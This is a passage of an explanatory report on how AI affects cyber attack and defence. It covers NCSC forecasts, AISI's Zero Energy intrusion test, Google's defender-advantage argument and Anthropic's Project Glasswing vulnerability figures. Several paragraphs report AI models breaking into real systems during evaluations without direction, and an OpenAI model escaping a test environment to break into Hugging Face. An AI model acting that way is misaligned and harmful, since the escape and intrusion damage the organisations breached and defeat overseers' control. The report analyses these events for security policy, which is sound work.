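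One campaign is little evidence of how common such attacks are. It is compatible with Mandiant's view that 2025 was not the year AI directly caused breaches, because a few campaigns like this one could matter a great deal to the victims but hardly show up in a year of investigations.

In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, without any attacker directing them. Alexander Martin (2026) reported the incidents in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* for The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Most of the models got in by basic means, so these incidents don't meet the NCSC's description of an advanced attack. But they show that a model can break into a real organization without a person guiding each step.

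### Whether attacks have risen

On June 22, 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned that advanced AI would likely increase cyber risk in the coming months. The agencies expected AI to change both attack and defense, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's note on the statement, calls such joint warnings rare.

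Martin wrote on September 22, three months after the warning, that software makers had since issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. His *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that exploitation had still not risen comparably by early November, even though the maintainers of Linux had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. VulnCheck and Cisco Talos had found a similar gap between the number of flaws published and the number exploited.

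The gap is evidence that not every extra flaw leads quickly to extra attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the danger has passed. A record number of patches shows mainly that software makers are finding more flaws, many of which attackers may never have known about. But attackers can also use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days. Machines whose owners are slow to install the patch remain vulnerable long after that.

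On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents built for authorized security testing. The agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker, but they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Martin (2026) summarizes the post in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

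One of the agent tools was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some incidents caused downtime and others left attackers with a foothold inside the network. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had already described the activity as fast and large in scale but low in sophistication. He called it "the new normal" for the internet in his weekly newsletter, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026).

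A rise in attacks that use AI doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall, because some attackers may have switched tools. Martin gives no figure for the size of the rise. The NCSC observed that the agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so reports of them may have grown faster than their use. Still, the NCSC had seen no matching rise in exploitation three weeks earlier and was now describing incidents across multiple sectors, a change that is hard to attribute entirely to better detection.

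Total counts of attacks don't show how effectively attackers are using AI either. In 2024 the NCSC proposed that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively, but attacks can become more numerous and damaging for other reasons, such as a conflict between states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports a count by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, that does not separate attacks with AI from those without it. In October 2026, a sabotage campaign against refrigeration in more than 700 French stores caused fires and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. The French government blamed Iran in a statement that Whitehouse quotes, which did not mention AI.

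The November post is more relevant to two other forecasts. In 2024 the NCSC said there was a realistic possibility, meaning slightly less than even odds, that expertise, money and good data would matter less as better models spread. By late 2026, attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. That is close to the outcome the NCSC had considered possible.

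In 2025 the team had also been almost certain that some systems would keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion would not. It saw only a remote chance of universal access to defensive AI by 2027. The incidents of autumn 2026 fit this forecast, since the NCSC judged that standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attackers mostly reached organizations that had left a password exposed or a service unprotected.

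### The warning of December 2026

A week after that post, a test raised doubts about how safe the better-protected organizations are. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company with valuable commercial research. The network followed many recommended practices, and its builders had not planted a route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, after an older one had failed every time.

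GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. In April 2026, Mythos had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, which simulated a small, weakly defended network.

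The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet official security standards. "Possible" isn't a term on the NCSC's probability scale, and "likely" starts at 55 percent, so the phrase is looser than the wording of its formal assessments. The agency also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organization.

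That caution is reasonable. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended. Most importantly, nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. In Lohn's model of attackers who learn from failure, whether many layers of defense hold depends on the chance of detection at each try, and in Zero Energy that chance was zero. The NCSC thinks real attacks of this kind would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

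The test is stronger evidence against the NCSC's 2025 forecast than Anthropic's espionage case was, because the models needed no help and the target was well protected. But it was only a test, and the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would do. The attacks that the NCSC described in November were automated but unsophisticated. With less than a month left before 2027, no known attack has contradicted the forecast, though the ability that it treated as distant already exists.

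That ability may soon spread beyond a few companies. According to KBY Technologies, AISI has reported that open models trail the best models by four to six months, and the NCSC therefore expects open models to gain comparable hacking ability, likely during 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. The NCSC now considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, and it advises organizations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to patch the rest within hours.

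The NCSC has begun to predict which side AI will favor. Its annual review of November 2026 states that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, though Martin quotes its warning that this "is not a given". Six weeks earlier, David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, had argued that AI would help attackers more in the short term. The two judgments are compatible if defenders need time to put AI to use, in which case their advantage will be mostly theoretical until they do.

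## Google's argument that AI can reverse the attacker's advantage

Google predicted a lasting advantage for defenders more than two years before the NCSC did. On February 16, 2024, Phil Venables, then head of security at Google Cloud, and Royal Hansen, then a vice president of engineering, announced the company's AI Cyber Defense Initiative in *How AI can strengthen digital security* (2024). Google's white paper *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) gives the full argument and presents AI as the best opportunity to reverse the defender's dilemma.

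### Why defenders would gain more

Google traces the attacker's advantage to the way the digital world grew. The internet's designers built it to keep data moving and gave little thought to checking who was sending it. Programmers then built software in layers, each of which hid the complexity beneath it and added its own flaws. Attackers can pick any of millions of organizations, most of which have no IT staff, and a flaw they find can stay secret for years.

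AI could help with the complexity by reading an entire codebase and showing engineers how it really behaves. It could also help them rewrite old programs in languages that prevent memory errors, which cause the most severe flaws. If defenders' AI also searches code more thoroughly than any person can, attackers will have fewer flaws that only they know about.

Google's most important claim is that defenders as a group should gain more than attackers if AI gives small organizations the equivalent of a competent security expert. All attackers have at least some skill, while tens of thousands of these organizations have little or none. Google wants to build this help into the browsers, phones and cloud services that people already use. An accounting firm would then get its patches without having to install anything, which would remove the bottleneck in Lohn and Jackson's patching model.

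Google imagines an eventual "digital immune system". When somebody attacks one customer, AI would identify the flaw, write and test a fix, and send the fix to all other customers. Google conceded that no complete system of this kind existed in 2024.

In an interview with Cybersecurity Dive the following month, Venables also argued that defenders can tune an AI on their own systems and records, while an attacker needs one that works against everybody. He said an attacker who already had all of an organization's data would have no need to attack it.

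Google's claim about expertise is incomplete because Google compares organizations only with existing attackers, and AI also helps people who previously lacked the skill to attack. So whether defenders gain more depends on how quickly AI's help reaches small organizations. Google called the defenders' data advantage fragile, since some attackers will have better models than some defenders, and attackers can steal or subvert the defenders' models.

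### Google's figures for its own tools

Google supported its case with results from tools it was already using. The table includes one tool, Magika, from Venables and Hansen's announcement.

| Tool | Reported result | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service | Up to 70% better detection of malicious scripts, up to 300% better identification of exploits | Comparison with traditional tools |
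| RETVec, a small text model in Gmail | 38% better spam detection, more than 19% fewer false alarms | Comparison with Gmail's baseline |
| Magika, which identifies file types | 30% more accurate overall, up to 95% more precise on difficult types | Comparison with conventional methods |
| Generative AI for incident analysts | 51% less time and better results | Google's own security teams |
| Gemini, writing fixes | Fixed 15% of bugs, or hundreds in total | Bugs that automated checks had found in Google's software |
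| Gemini, writing fuzzing tests | Up to 30% more code tested | More than 120 open-source projects |
| Enhanced Safe Browsing | More than 3 million warnings a day | Count of warnings to Chrome users |

Google gave no sample sizes for the comparisons, and the "up to" figures are best cases. Some of the percentages are also ambiguous. If the Gmail figure means that the filter caught 38 percent more spam, the old filter cannot have caught more than about 72 percent. Google may instead have meant that less spam got through. (The white paper also says that a Google product finds two to four times as many true cases of money laundering, which has little to do with cybersecurity.)

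These figures suggest that AI can make particular defensive tasks faster or more accurate. They don't measure whether break-ins became rarer or how attackers responded. The figure for fixes is the most informative, because finding bugs helps little unless somebody fixes them, and in early 2024 people still had to fix the other 85 percent of the bugs.

### Requests to governments and a forecast

Google asked governments to let companies keep training models on public data, to release useful security data that governments hold, and to make it easier for public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to buy AI defenses. It opposed rules that would let users opt out of AI security functions, because one compromised account can endanger everyone else on a network. Google also argued that human oversight of automated defenses should depend on the risk, and that sanctions should keep the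 most advanced technology from hostile states.

Google sells security software and, through Mandiant, services for responding to break-ins. Looser purchasing rules and free use of public data would therefore benefit its business as well as its customers' security. That commercial interest is a reason to check Google's claims independently, though its point about opt-outs is sound regardless.

Venables expected AI to give defenders a significant advantage within three to five years, or between early 2027 and early 2029. His counterpart at Amazon's cloud business, Chris Betz, thought it was too early to say who would benefit more. Kelly Shortridge of the cloud company Fastly had called generative AI "pretty much a solution in search of a problem", especially in cybersecurity.

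The forecast isn't due yet, but Venables named some early signs: security teams should get more done, monitor more of their systems with the same staff, and deal with newly known threats faster. He said fewer attacks and incidents would come later. Verizon found that organizations now take longer to fix flaws fully, which is evidence that they are not dealing with new threats faster.

### Acting on live systems

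In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Chismon objects that defenders face problems attackers don't when they let AI act. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but defenders often have no such signal. As Martin reports the argument, defenders also act on the systems they are trying to protect, where a bad patch or firewall rule can do as much harm as an attack. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it to the company's board, which has no such hold over attackers.

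However, some defensive work produces a clear signal of whether it succeeded. An AI that repairs a program can rerun the exploit to see whether it still works, then run the program's ordinary tests. It can do this on a copy, so a failed attempt harms nobody. Chismon's argument therefore applies less to software makers than to the people who run hospitals' networks. But a fix can pass its tests and still be bad. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

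Chismon and Google reach different conclusions, but both base oversight of automated actions on risk. Chismon advises organizations to consider how far an action reaches, how much damage it could do and whether they can reverse it, and to start with harmless tasks such as summarizing threat reports. But he considers safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem, so he tells organizations not to wait for it.

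The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a related reason to expect attackers to have an advantage in the near term. AI can help attackers do research, find bugs and write deceptive messages in fewer, faster steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without interrupting the organization's work, and a faster model shortens only part of this process.

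### Cost, automation and errors

CNAS, the think tank that published *Tipping the Scales* in 2025, identified three trends that could make AI favor attackers. The first is the cost of running the best models. If good results require a lot of computing, an attacker can concentrate it on one promising part of a network, while the defender has to check everything. The second is full automation, which could make large attacks fast enough to support an invasion. The third is AI's errors, which CNAS expected to hurt defenders more because many attackers don't mind collateral damage.

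The cost argument depends on what defenders have to check. When a browser maker searches its code for flaws once, every user benefits, so the cost per user is tiny. But each company has its own mix of machines, passwords and permissions, and nobody else will pay to examine it. AISI's simulated break-ins typically cost a few hundred dollars or less, so a large company could easily afford many such tests, but it would also have to fix the weaknesses they found.

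Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity scholar at Georgia Tech, answers the other two points in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. He argues that AI is good at recognizing patterns in large amounts of data, which defenders need to do, and weak at the creativity and deception that attackers need. Automation makes attacks faster but also easier to notice. Errors can also ruin an espionage operation, for example if the AI breaks into the wrong company or invents the data it was supposed to steal.

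His main example is an incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model carried out 17,600 actions within four days, and Hugging Face's own AI agents helped detect it almost at once. The example supports his point about noise, but the model still got in, and a criminal who wants to lock files and demand money may not care about being noticed an hour later.

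Maschmeyer expects attackers to have an advantage for now, because many organizations are slow to adopt AI and treat security as paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies will likely be the easiest targets. Once AI defenses are widespread, he expects large, capable organizations to become even harder to attack. He also suggests exploiting the weaknesses of attacking AI agents by feeding them false information and pointless tasks that use up their computing budget, which would reverse CNAS's cost argument.

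The National Academies also see long-term potential for defenders, for much the same reason as Venables. An AI that continuously checks, repairs and monitors a network works better the more information it has about the network, and the owner has more of this information than an outsider. An organization has this advantage only if it knows what it owns. The advantage also doesn't extend to open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

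### Mythos as a test of the argument

Google predicted in 2024 that AI able to find vulnerabilities and write exploits would help defenders more than attackers. Early results from its own systems were encouraging. In October 2024 its Big Sleep agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, previously known only to attackers, in time to stop them from using it. That October, Google reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one.

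Claude Mythos Preview provided a much larger test of the prediction. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model on April 7, 2026, gives examples of flaws the model found that people and automated tools had missed for years. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the video program from which Lohn and Jackson took their estimate for fuzzing. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. This supports Lohn and Jackson's distinction between a fast searcher and a creative one, and it makes Maschmeyer's doubts about AI's creativity less convincing, at least for finding flaws.

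Anthropic gave defenders first access to the model through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

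Companies that searched their own code found many flaws. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before. The Hacker News reported that by October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that Glasswing uncovered between April and July. Anthropic expected the true number to be higher because only some of the partners had answered its survey. There is no public count of how many of these flaws the partners fixed.

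Open-source projects have made slower progress. As Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to these projects by May 22, and 97 had a patch. The dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the AI found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
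| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 5,087 |
| Patched by the projects | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch had risen from 6 to 12 percent, and many of the reports were recent. But most candidate flaws had not reached the projects, because people have to check them first. Projects could ask for unchecked reports, but their own volunteers then had to do the checking. The developers of the data-transfer tool cURL rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

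VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, while Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted entries labeled "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic's figure includes every flaw that a project patched after receiving the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes flaws that companies quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of patches written, but neither measures how many users have installed them.

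Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic. Early patching may be one reason, but some of the flaws were probably of little use to attackers anyway.

Glasswing therefore supports Google's argument in the case of companies that have engineers and control their own code. It also shows that finding flaws first is not enough when unpaid volunteers have to fix them. Google paid too little attention to this difference in its 2024 argument about discovery, although the "immune system" it described would depend on rapid repairs.

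### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that many AI companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already not far behind it in the *ExploitGym* tests. If open models trail the best ones by four to six months, as AISI estimates, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and October. By early November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no patch.

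Duplicate reports are another sign that the lead is short. VulnCheck reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Patrick Garrity, who keeps the count, had warned that other people would find the same flaws if Anthropic's reports waited too long. People who report a duplicate are helping, but an attacker who found the same flaw would not report it.

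A developer can prolong the head start by controlling who uses its model, but the controls can also block defenders' work. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July break-in with Claude models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used Chinese open models instead. In October, Anthropic opened a wider program for vetted security professionals, with three levels of access. The Hacker News reports that in one test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards at the level for defensive work still blocked 46. At the level for authorized attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The National Academies expect access controls to help only temporarily, because advanced models spread in too many ways.

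Even a flaw discovered in secret can take defenders years to fix if many systems share the flawed component. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. But every organization that relies on the weak algorithms has to replace them, and the two companies don't expect to do so themselves until the first half of 2027.
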